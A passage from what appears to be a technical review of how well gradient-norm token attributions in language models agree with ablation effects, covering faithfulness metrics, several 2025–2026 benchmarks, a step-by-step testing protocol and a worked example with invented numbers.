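where $m$ is the number of tokens. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another scores them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The second set is the square of the first, so the rankings are the same, but the original Soft-NS keeps 1.8 words for the first method and 1.26 for the second. After the adjustment, the two methods have identical scores for every $\pi$. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area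 under the resulting curve.

In the adjusted Soft-NS test on the same film reviews, random scores fell to last place. This is an improvement, but the adjusted measures still depend on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. Scores of 0.9, 0.89 and 0.3 would give a different result from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, although both sets rank the words identically. A gradient norm has no natural scale from 0 to 1, so its test result depends partly on how the researcher rescales it. To test only the ranking, we should use the words' ranks instead of their scores.

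The fix doesn't remove the need for a random baseline either. On short film reviews with Mistral-7B, random scores had the highest adjusted Soft-NC of all nine methods. A single dataset can also distort an average, because Soft-NC can exceed 1 when removing part of a prompt changes the prediction more than blanking all of it. For Llama on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the adjusted scores ranged from about 1.6 to 2.4. Grad-ELLM had the best average over five datasets, but without BoolQ it would have ranked behind attention and two other methods.

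### A protocol

A researcher who wants to know whether gradient norms identify the tokens a model relies on can proceed as follows:

1. **State the hypothesis and the scalar output first.** An example is "Within a prompt, tokens with larger contrastive gradient norms cause larger changes in the Paris–Rome logit difference when removed." The researcher should also decide in advance how to treat the first and final tokens, because excluding them later could turn a failure into a success.
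2. **Ablate every position.** Testing only the top-ranked tokens can show that some of them matter little, but it can't identify an important token that the gradient missed. A 50-token prompt needs 50 extra runs, which can share batches.
3. **Compare ranks within each prompt.** Spearman's rank correlation works well here, and the researcher can then average it over prompts. Pooling tokens from different prompts would mix the ranking with differences in the model's confidence. Since a gradient norm has no sign, the comparison should use the absolute size of each ablation effect.
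4. **Include baselines.** At minimum, these should be a random ranking, a ranking by recency alone and a position-matched ranking. For the last of these, the researcher can borrow the gradient norms of another prompt of the same length, which keeps the influence of position but breaks the link with the words.
5. **Ablate groups.** Single removals miss redundant tokens such as "Eiffel" and "Parisians" in the earlier example. The effect of removing both, minus the sum of the two separate effects, shows how far they interact. A 50-token prompt has 1,225 pairs, so the researcher should choose likely ones, such as repeated mentions of one entity, and compare them with random pairs.
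6. **Repeat the test with another kind of ablation.** Deletion and a plausible substitute are a useful pair, because they break different things.
7. **Report intervals over prompts.** The researcher should resample whole prompts, since effects within one prompt aren't independent.

The random baseline is essential because removing almost anything can damage a prediction. Basu and Chakraborty compared raw comprehensiveness with their own test on 120 combinations of model, task and measure. They removed steps of a model's written reasoning instead of tokens. In one case, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model classifying sentiment, the raw score was high, at 0.86, but the selected steps beat random ones only 20% of the time.

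Their random sets match the selected tokens in number but not in position, which matters for gradients because both gradient norms and ablation effects vary with position. Herasimchyk and colleagues zeroed one embedding at a time in 256-token prompts and averaged the absolute change in the predicted token's logit at each position. Across ten models, this profile differed from the gradient profile by an average Wasserstein distance of 0.06, or about 15 positions. Two measures with such similar profiles could correlate within a prompt even if neither depended much on the words.

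Results from Gemma-3 1B show why the second kind of ablation matters. Liu and colleagues tested the model on LAMBADA, a collection of stories whose last word is hard to guess without the whole passage. With zeros, removing the tokens with the largest gradient norms gave an AOPC of 1.64, compared with 0.42 for random tokens. With padding tokens, the scores were 0.80 and 0.63. The gradient norm beat random selection in both tests, but its score was about four times as high with zeros and only about 1.3 times as high with padding tokens.

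The wording of the task can also change the result. Basu and Chakraborty gave GPT-2 three versions of the instruction for judging sentence pairs, and the win rates for gradients were 14.7%, 24.0% and 68.6%. GPT-2 was right about a third of the time, which is chance for three possible answers, so these results may not hold for models that can do the task. A test of factual recall should include several wordings and separate results for prompts the model answers correctly.

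The gradients and the ablations must come from the same model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) compared ablation effects across models on yes/no questions. Median agreement between models was 0.451 for removing whole sentences, but only 0.168 for removing single words. The size of an ablation's effect was fairly consistent across models, but its direction, towards "yes" or "no", was not.

Liu and colleagues give a useful model for reporting intervals: they calculated the difference between two methods on each of 1,000 passages and gave a 95% confidence interval for the average. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, Fisher Scope beat gradient × input by 0.036, with an interval from 0.024 to 0.048. The difference is clearly not zero, but it is only about 3% of the score. They also picked the best of their three methods and the best of two baselines on the same passages they used for the test, which slightly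 favours the larger group. Choosing the methods on half of the passages and testing them on the other half would avoid this.

### A worked example

In this example, the prompt is "The old Colosseum is in central", the target is "Rome", and we assume each word is one token. The numbers below are invented. The scalar output is the log-probability of "Rome", and the ablation replaces one embedding at a time with zeros.

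| Position | Token | Gradient norm | Log-probability drop | Gradient rank | Ablation rank | Recency rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | old | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | Colosseum | 0.8 | 3.0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | is | 0.2 | 0.05 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | in | 0.4 | 0.9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | central | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

With no ties, Spearman's correlation is

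$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a token's two ranks and $n$ is the number of tokens. For the gradient, the squared differences are 9, 1, 4, 0, 4 and 4, which add up to 22, so $\rho = 1 - 132/210 = 0.37$. Leaving out tokens and ranking the rest again gives these results:

| Tokens included | Gradient and ablation | Recency and ablation |
|---|---|---|
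| All six | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Without the first | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Without the first and the last | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Over all six tokens, the gradient ranking barely does better than ranking by recency, which ignores the words. Most of its disagreement with ablation comes from "The", which has the second-highest gradient norm, although zeroing it hardly affects the prediction. Without "The", the gradient ranking does much better than recency, and it puts the four middle tokens in the same order as ablation. These results fit the idea that position distorts the gradient at the two ends of the prompt, while the words determine the order in between.

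The researcher would need to see the same pattern over many prompts to establish this, because a single prompt could show it by chance. A random order of five tokens reaches a correlation of 0.70 or more about 12% of the time, and a random order of four matches perfectly one time in 24 on average.

Rank correlation also hides the most important error, which is that the gradient ranks "central" first although removing "Colosseum" has the largest effect. Removing "Colosseum" lowers the log probability of "Rome" by 3.0, which divides its probability by about 20. Removing "central" lowers it by 0.6, which divides the probability by about 1.8. Anyone who looked only at the top gradient token would miss the word that identifies the city, so it helps to report how often the two methods agree on the top token as well as the correlation.

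The drop for "central" needs a second test because the model's prediction is computed at that position. If replacing "central" with "downtown" lowers the log-probability by only 0.1, most of the 0.6 drop came from damaging the final position. The token the gradient ranks first would then look even less important.

### What ablation can't settle

An ablation result depends on what replaces the token. Deleting "Eiffel", replacing its embedding with a zero vector and swapping it for "Colosseum" create three different inputs, and the model may rely on "Eiffel" to a different degree in each comparison. A conclusion is more secure if two kinds of ablation agree, but they can still share a flaw, such as when deletion and random replacement both break the grammar, as they usually do.

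F-Fidelity, a 2025 method that Basu and Chakraborty discuss, fine-tunes the model to make ablated prompts more familiar to it. But the test then applies to the fine-tuned model, which may have learned to use different words from the original model.

A small effect doesn't prove that the model didn't use a token in the original run. If "Eiffel" is missing, the model may get the same answer from "Parisians", even if it relied mainly on "Eiffel" when it had both. Group ablation can reveal that the two words are interchangeable, but not how much each contributed when both were present.

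Ablation can only show whether sensitivity to tiny changes, which the gradient norm measures, is a good guide to the effect of the particular change the researcher made. A mismatch between ablation and gradient norm therefore does not mean that the gradient is wrong.

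## How well have gradient norms matched ablation so far?

The protocol in the previous section compares gradient norms with single-token ablation inside each prompt. Researchers have mostly run easier tests, either comparing the two measures after averaging over many prompts, or removing a block of top-ranked tokens and comparing the damage with that from removing random tokens. Gradient norms do well on both tests, but token position may explain part of this. Their results on long prompts are more mixed.

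### Agreement averaged over prompts

Herasimchyk and colleagues used ablation to check that their rollout theory didn't depend on gradients alone. In the test mentioned in the previous section, they zeroed one embedding at a time and compared the average effect at each position with the average gradient norm at that position.

The Wasserstein distance between the two profiles averaged 0.06 and ranged from 0.03 to 0.10, or about 8 to 25 positions in a 256-token prompt. MPT-30B, Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B had the closest match, and Falcon-RW-7B the poorest. A flat profile would have matched worse, with a distance of at least 0.14, because its average position is 50% of the way through the prompt, while the average for the ablation influence was about 64%. The gradient's average was about 62%, slightly too early.

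This shows that gradients and zeroing give high scores to similar positions on average, but not that the gradient identifies the right token in a given prompt. Suppose the gradient scores of two tokens are 3 and 1 in one prompt and 1 and 3 in another, while the ablation effects are 1 and 3 in the first prompt and 3 and 1 in the second. Both measures average 2 at each position, so their profiles are identical, but in both prompts the token with the higher gradient score has the smaller ablation effect.

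The five models that use ALiBi show how little the words matter in this comparison. Their rollouts contain no information about the particular words in a prompt. These are the distances from the ablation profile:

| Model | Gradient profile | Rollout without content |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-RW-7B | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| MPT-7B | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| MPT-30B | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| BLOOM-176B | 0.06 | 0.17 |

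BLOOM-176B was the only model for which the gradient matched the effects of ablation clearly better than a calculation that doesn't use the tokens' content. For Falcon, that calculation was slightly closer than the gradient.

The two profiles also measure different outputs: the gradient profile uses the predicted token's probability, while the ablation profile uses its logit. Prompts with a nearly certain prediction therefore count for little in the gradient profile but can still count fully in the ablation profile. This mismatch may account for some of the 0.06, and the profiles might agree more closely if both used the same output.

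### Removing the top-ranked tokens

The Jacobian Scopes benchmark of Liu and colleagues depends on which tokens the gradient picks in each prompt. They tested six models on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets, LAMBADA (limited to passages of at least 50 words) and IWSLT2017 (German TED talks with English translations). Each IWSLT2017 prompt gives the German text and the English translation without its last word, which the model has to predict.

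In the main test, they zeroed each method's top-ranked tokens and calculated AOPC from the top 5%, 10% and 20%. They print these scores as negative numbers, but this report omits the minus signs, so a higher score means the zeroed tokens mattered more.

On LLaMA-3.2 1B and LAMBADA, random tokens scored 0.26. Tokens with the largest gradient norm of the target's logit, which Liu and colleagues call Semantic Scope, scored 1.30. Integrated gradients scored 1.19, their version of gradient × input scored 1.28, and Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope both scored 1.32. All the gradient methods did far better than random tokens, and the differences among them were small.

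It is unclear how large a fall in log-probability these scores represent. The printed formula gives an area, and if the fractions are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, the weights on the three falls add up to 0.15. A score of 1.32 would then mean an average fall of 8.8, which divides the target's probability by about 6,600. But the table's caption describes the scores as averages over the three fractions. If Liu and colleagues divided the area by its width, the average fall is 1.32 and the probability drops to about a quarter of its original value. If they entered the fractions as 5, 10 and 20, the average fall is 0.088 and the probability drops by about 8%. The ratio between two scores is the same in all three cases, so ratios are safer to interpret than the scores.

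By this measure, the gradient norm scored 3.2 to 6.1 times as high as random selection across the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

### Which gradient method does best

In the benchmark's main result, the best Scope significantly beat the best baseline in 10 of the 12 combinations. The best Scope was Fisher Scope in seven combinations and Temperature Scope in five. It was never the plain gradient norm, so this result isn't about that method. The plain norm had a better average than both integrated gradients and gradient × input in only six combinations, and Liu and colleagues report no significance tests for it.

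The margins in the 10 wins ranged from 0.029 (about 4% of the winning score) to 0.162 (about 10%). The largest p-value among these wins was 0.0004, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with 12 tests. In the other two combinations, both on translation, the difference was inconclusive for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and integrated gradients won for Gemma-3 4B.

Fisher Scope scored higher than the plain norm in all 12 combinations. This is surprising because the test measures the target's log-probability, but Fisher Scope doesn't use the target. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a token with a large effect on the whole distribution usually also affects each of the likely next tokens, so the distribution is a better guide than a single logit.

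The plain norm uses the target's logit, but the test measures the target's log-probability, which could also explain part of the gap. A token that raises every logit equally changes the target's logit without changing its log-probability, and such a shift doesn't affect Fisher Scope either. Liu and colleagues didn't include the gradient norm of the log-probability, which would have tested this explanation.

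Fisher Scope uses only one direction of change in the final hidden state. With LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, using 256 directions raised the score only slightly and needed 256 times as many backward passes. One direction therefore seems to be enough for this test, even though it leaves out most of the distribution's sensitivity.

### Zeros and padding tokens

Liu and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark with padding tokens instead of zeros. The LAMBADA scores for random tokens and for the plain gradient norm were as follows:

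| Model | Random, zeros | Gradient norm, zeros | Random, padding | Gradient norm, padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 0.26 | 1.30 | 0.41 | 1.63 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.23 | 1.16 | 0.34 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.35 | 1.68 | 0.51 | 2.00 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.54 | 1.73 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.42 | 1.64 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 0.29 | 1.78 | 0.25 | 0.51 |

The gradient norm beat random selection in every row, and on the translation data too. But for the Gemma models, the size of its advantage depended heavily on the filler. Padding raised the gradient norm's scores for the LLaMA and Qwen models and lowered them for Gemma.

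The choice of replacement for ablated tokens affected the results most for Gemma-3 1B. When zeros replaced the tokens, the five gradient methods scored between 0.69 and 1.67 on LAMBADA, so the choice of method seemed to matter a great deal. When padding tokens replaced them, all five scored 0.80 or 0.81, and integrated gradients went from clearly last to a tie for first. Replacing randomly chosen tokens with padding scored 0.63, so most of the damage came from putting padding tokens anywhere in the text.

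Liu and colleagues conclude that their main result is robust because one of their Scopes had the best or joint best average in all 12 combinations with padding tokens. That seems fair for LLaMA and Qwen, where the Scopes kept their lead over the baselines. For Gemma-3 1B, the ties show only that this test did not distinguish the methods. Liu and colleagues report significance tests for zeros but not for padding.

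### A missing comparison with recency

The benchmark doesn't include a ranking by recency alone, so we can't tell how much of the gradient's advantage comes from favoring tokens near the end of the prompt. Liu and colleagues don't mention excluding the first or final token from the ranking, so some of the measured fall may come from damage to the final position.

This effect could be large. Suppose zeroing the final token caused the entire fall in log-probability and zeroing any other token did nothing. A random selection would contain the final token 5%, 10% or 20% of the time, depending on the fraction removed. Under AOPC's weighting of these fractions, random selection would get 12.5% of the maximum score. Any method that always ranked the final token near the top would get the full score, eight times as much.

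A ranking that always picks the last few tokens, whatever they are, could therefore achieve the observed advantage of three to six times. This doesn't mean that gradient norms pick tokens by position. In a translation prompt, the German source word is usually far from the end, so a ranking by recency might do poorly and would then be a useful baseline.

The benchmark also lacks an estimate of the highest achievable score. Ranking tokens by the measured effect of ablating each one alone would give a rough estimate, but this ranking could miss the most damaging set if some tokens are redundant.

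### Finding a needle in a long prompt

LAMBADA passages are short compared with many prompts people now give language models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Fragile Truth of Saliency*, tested attribution on prompts of up to 10,000 tokens. They adapted the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the model has to retrieve one sentence from a long unrelated text. The needle was a made-up fact, for example that the password to the zone of Hagazin is "Yin". They placed it among essays on other subjects, between a system prompt at the start and a question about the password at the end.

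They first checked that the model answered correctly, then scored every input token for its influence on the answer "Yin". Their hit ratio is the share of the total score that falls on the system prompt, the needle and the question together. They averaged it over needles placed between 10% and 90% of the way through the text.

The seven methods were:

- the gradient norm
- gradient × input
- attention rollout
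- TokenSHAP, which estimates a token's average effect when it joins random subsets of the prompt
- TDD, which reads the influence of tokens from hidden states through the unembedding matrix
- AtMan, which changes the attention to a token and measures the effect on the prediction
- AT2, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues that learns from ablations how much to count each attention head

Zhang and colleagues also proposed a method of their own, attention bias optimization (ABO). The table gives hit ratios in per cent, with a baseline that gives every token the same score:

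| Model | Prompt length | Equal scores | Gradient norm | AT2 | ABO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,000 | 7.5 | 11.5 | 21.2 | 41.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 4,000 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 6.6 | 18.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 1,000 | 7.2 | 10.2 | 20.4 | 45.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 10,000 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 5.6 | 15.4 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 1,000 | 8.2 | 9.4 | 21.8 | 38.9 |
| R1-distilled Qwen-14B | 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 5.0 | 15.4 |

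AT2 was the best existing method in all six rows. The gradient norm put about 90% of its total on irrelevant text at 1,000 tokens and nearly 99% at 10,000. It did even worse when the answer had several tokens. In one case, with the distilled Qwen model and 3,000-token prompts, its hit ratio was 2.69%, below the 2.73% for equal scores.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that attribution errors grow with context length. The share of the score on irrelevant text does grow, but it also grows for a baseline that gives every token an equal score, because the prompt gets longer while the number of relevant tokens stays at about 75. As length increased, the gradient norm's hit ratio fell from 1.5 to 1.2 times the baseline's for LLaMA-2, but rose from 1.4 to 1.6 times for Mistral and from 1.1 to 1.7 times for the distilled Qwen model. AT2's advantage over the baseline grew with length in all three models.

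### What the hit ratio measures

A method could rank every relevant token above every irrelevant one and still have a low hit ratio. Suppose each of 75 relevant tokens scores 100 times as high as each irrelevant one. The relevant tokens get 89% of the total score in a 1,000-token prompt, but only 43% in a 10,000-token prompt, because the small scores of thousands of irrelevant tokens add up.

This matters especially for gradient norms, which are never negative, so small scores can't cancel out. Zhang and colleagues assume that the unrelated text doesn't influence the answer, but they didn't remove it to check. The model could really be slightly sensitive to each unrelated token, even if none of those tokens affects which password it gives.

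The hit ratio doesn't show whether a method found the needle either. A method that put its whole score on the first or final token would get 100%, because the system prompt and the question both count as relevant. Together they contain roughly three quarters of the relevant tokens, so position bias should raise a method's score on this test. A separate figure for the needle would avoid the problem.

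This makes it odd that the gradient norm did so little better than equal scores. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that gradient norms were high at both ends of 2,048-token prompts in other models, and the same pattern here should have produced high hit ratios. Zhang and colleagues describe their gradient norm as L2 in one sentence and L1 in the next, but the choice of norm seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. We can't tell what explains it without an influence profile for the models they tested.

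### Pruning a long text

A second experiment by Zhang and colleagues is closer to an ablation test. They took questions from 2WikiMQA, part of the LongBench collection of long-text tasks, removed the lowest-scoring tokens first, and measured how often the model still answered correctly. These are the accuracies in per cent for Qwen3-14B:

| Tokens removed | Equal scores | Gradient norm | AT2 | ABO |
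|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59.0 | 80.5 | 82.1 | 82.3 |
| 50% | 45.5 | 79.6 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 41.0 | 56.0 | 65.1 |
| 95% | 0.0 | 10.1 | 36.2 | 51.2 |
| 97% | 0.0 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 15.6 |

The gradient norm was almost as good as the other methods at finding the half of the text that the model could do without, but much worse at choosing the few tokens worth keeping. With 5% of the text left, ABO gave about five times the accuracy that the gradient norm did. Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B showed the same pattern.

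This gives a more favorable picture of the gradient norm on long prompts than the hit ratio does. The ranking helps identify dispensable tokens even when most of the total score falls on irrelevant text. But a researcher who wants to know which word led to "Paris" needs the top of the ranking to be right, and the gradient norm did worst there.

These results should also be compared with a recency baseline. Zhang and colleagues call the task multiple-choice, yet accuracy with equal scores fell to 0%, which is below chance. Pruning may have removed so much of the question or the instructions that the model no longer gave a usable answer. If so, part of the gradient norm's advantage could come from high scores on a question at the end of the prompt, which would protect the question from pruning.

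### Attention bias optimization

ABO gives each input token $i$ an adjustable number $\alpha_i$, which it adds to the attention scores that every head in every layer computes for that token. It then searches for the numbers that minimize

$$-\log p_{\alpha}(y) + \lambda \sum_i \sigma(\alpha_i)$$

Here $p_{\alpha}(y)$ is the target's probability with the added numbers in place, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term rewards extra attention to tokens that support the target, while the second keeps extra attention small elsewhere. The scores are the values of $\alpha_i$ after the search.

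The idea for ABO came from prompts with three contradictory passwords, where the model tended to give the first one. When Zhang and colleagues increased attention to the second password, its probability rose from about 14% to about 40%, and it eventually replaced the first as the model's answer. So ABO's scores have a causal basis, but they describe the effect of attending more to a token, which can differ from the effect of removing it.

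Some of ABO's lead on the hit ratio may come from the penalty, which lowers the scores of unhelpful tokens. Changing the gaps between scores can raise the hit ratio without improving the ranking. If 75 relevant tokens score 2 each and 925 others score 1 each, the hit ratio is 14%. Raising every score to the fourth power lifts it to 56% without changing the order of the tokens. The pruning results are better evidence for ABO because they depend only on that order.

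The search takes 50 to 200 steps per prediction, while a gradient norm needs one backward pass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the results can also vary between runs.

### Hessian-based scores

Pramanik and colleagues compared HETA, their method based on second derivatives, with nine others, including integrated gradients but not the plain gradient norm. One of their tests used 2,000 passages that began with part of a story, continued with a science text containing an answer, and ended with a question about the science. The measure is the share of the score that falls on the words supporting the answer, minus the share that falls on the story.

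HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on the four models, and integrated gradients scored between −0.41 and −0.28. But Pramanik and colleagues say that the token scores for each passage sum to one, and HETA's token scores are never negative, so the difference between the two shares can't exceed 1. Either the definition leaves out a step, or the table uses another scale. The order of the methods may still be right, but the size of HETA's lead has no clear meaning.

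The story always came first in these passages, so position could also explain some of the results. Integrated gradients tends to give high scores to early tokens in language models, which would lower its result here whatever the words were. A method that favoured recent tokens would give the story low scores because of its position alone. Putting the story after the science text in half of the passages would separate the two explanations.

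The labels for the supporting words came from GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, although the table's caption describes them as human annotations. The test measures agreement with those labels and doesn't remove any tokens, so it provides little evidence about whether a gradient ranking matches ablation.

### Agreement within a prompt

None of these four papers reports the most direct comparison, a rank correlation within each prompt between gradient norms and the effects of removing single tokens. Herasimchyk and colleagues would have computed both measures for every token to draw their profiles, so the same kind of experiment could provide this correlation. The closest result is from Jain and Wallace, who compared gradients with word removal, but they used recurrent text classifiers, which differ greatly from decoder-only transformers.

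The papers also share a weakness, because each tests gradients alongside the researchers' own theory or method. Liu et al., Zhang et al. and Pramanik et al. all report that their own methods did better. Basu and Chakraborty's tests, described in the previous section, are more independent because their contribution is a way of testing attribution. Their results for gradients were mixed.

There is even less evidence on reasoning models. The distilled Qwen model in the needle test learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, but the task only required it to retrieve a word. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues collected 50 school mathematics problems that a similar model had misread. They increased the model's attention to the words it had overlooked and report that it then solved 45 of the problems. One of their examples casts some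 doubt on this count, because the final answer is 605 both before and after the correction. They also chose the overlooked words by hand, so the experiment doesn't show whether a gradient norm, or even ABO, would have found them.
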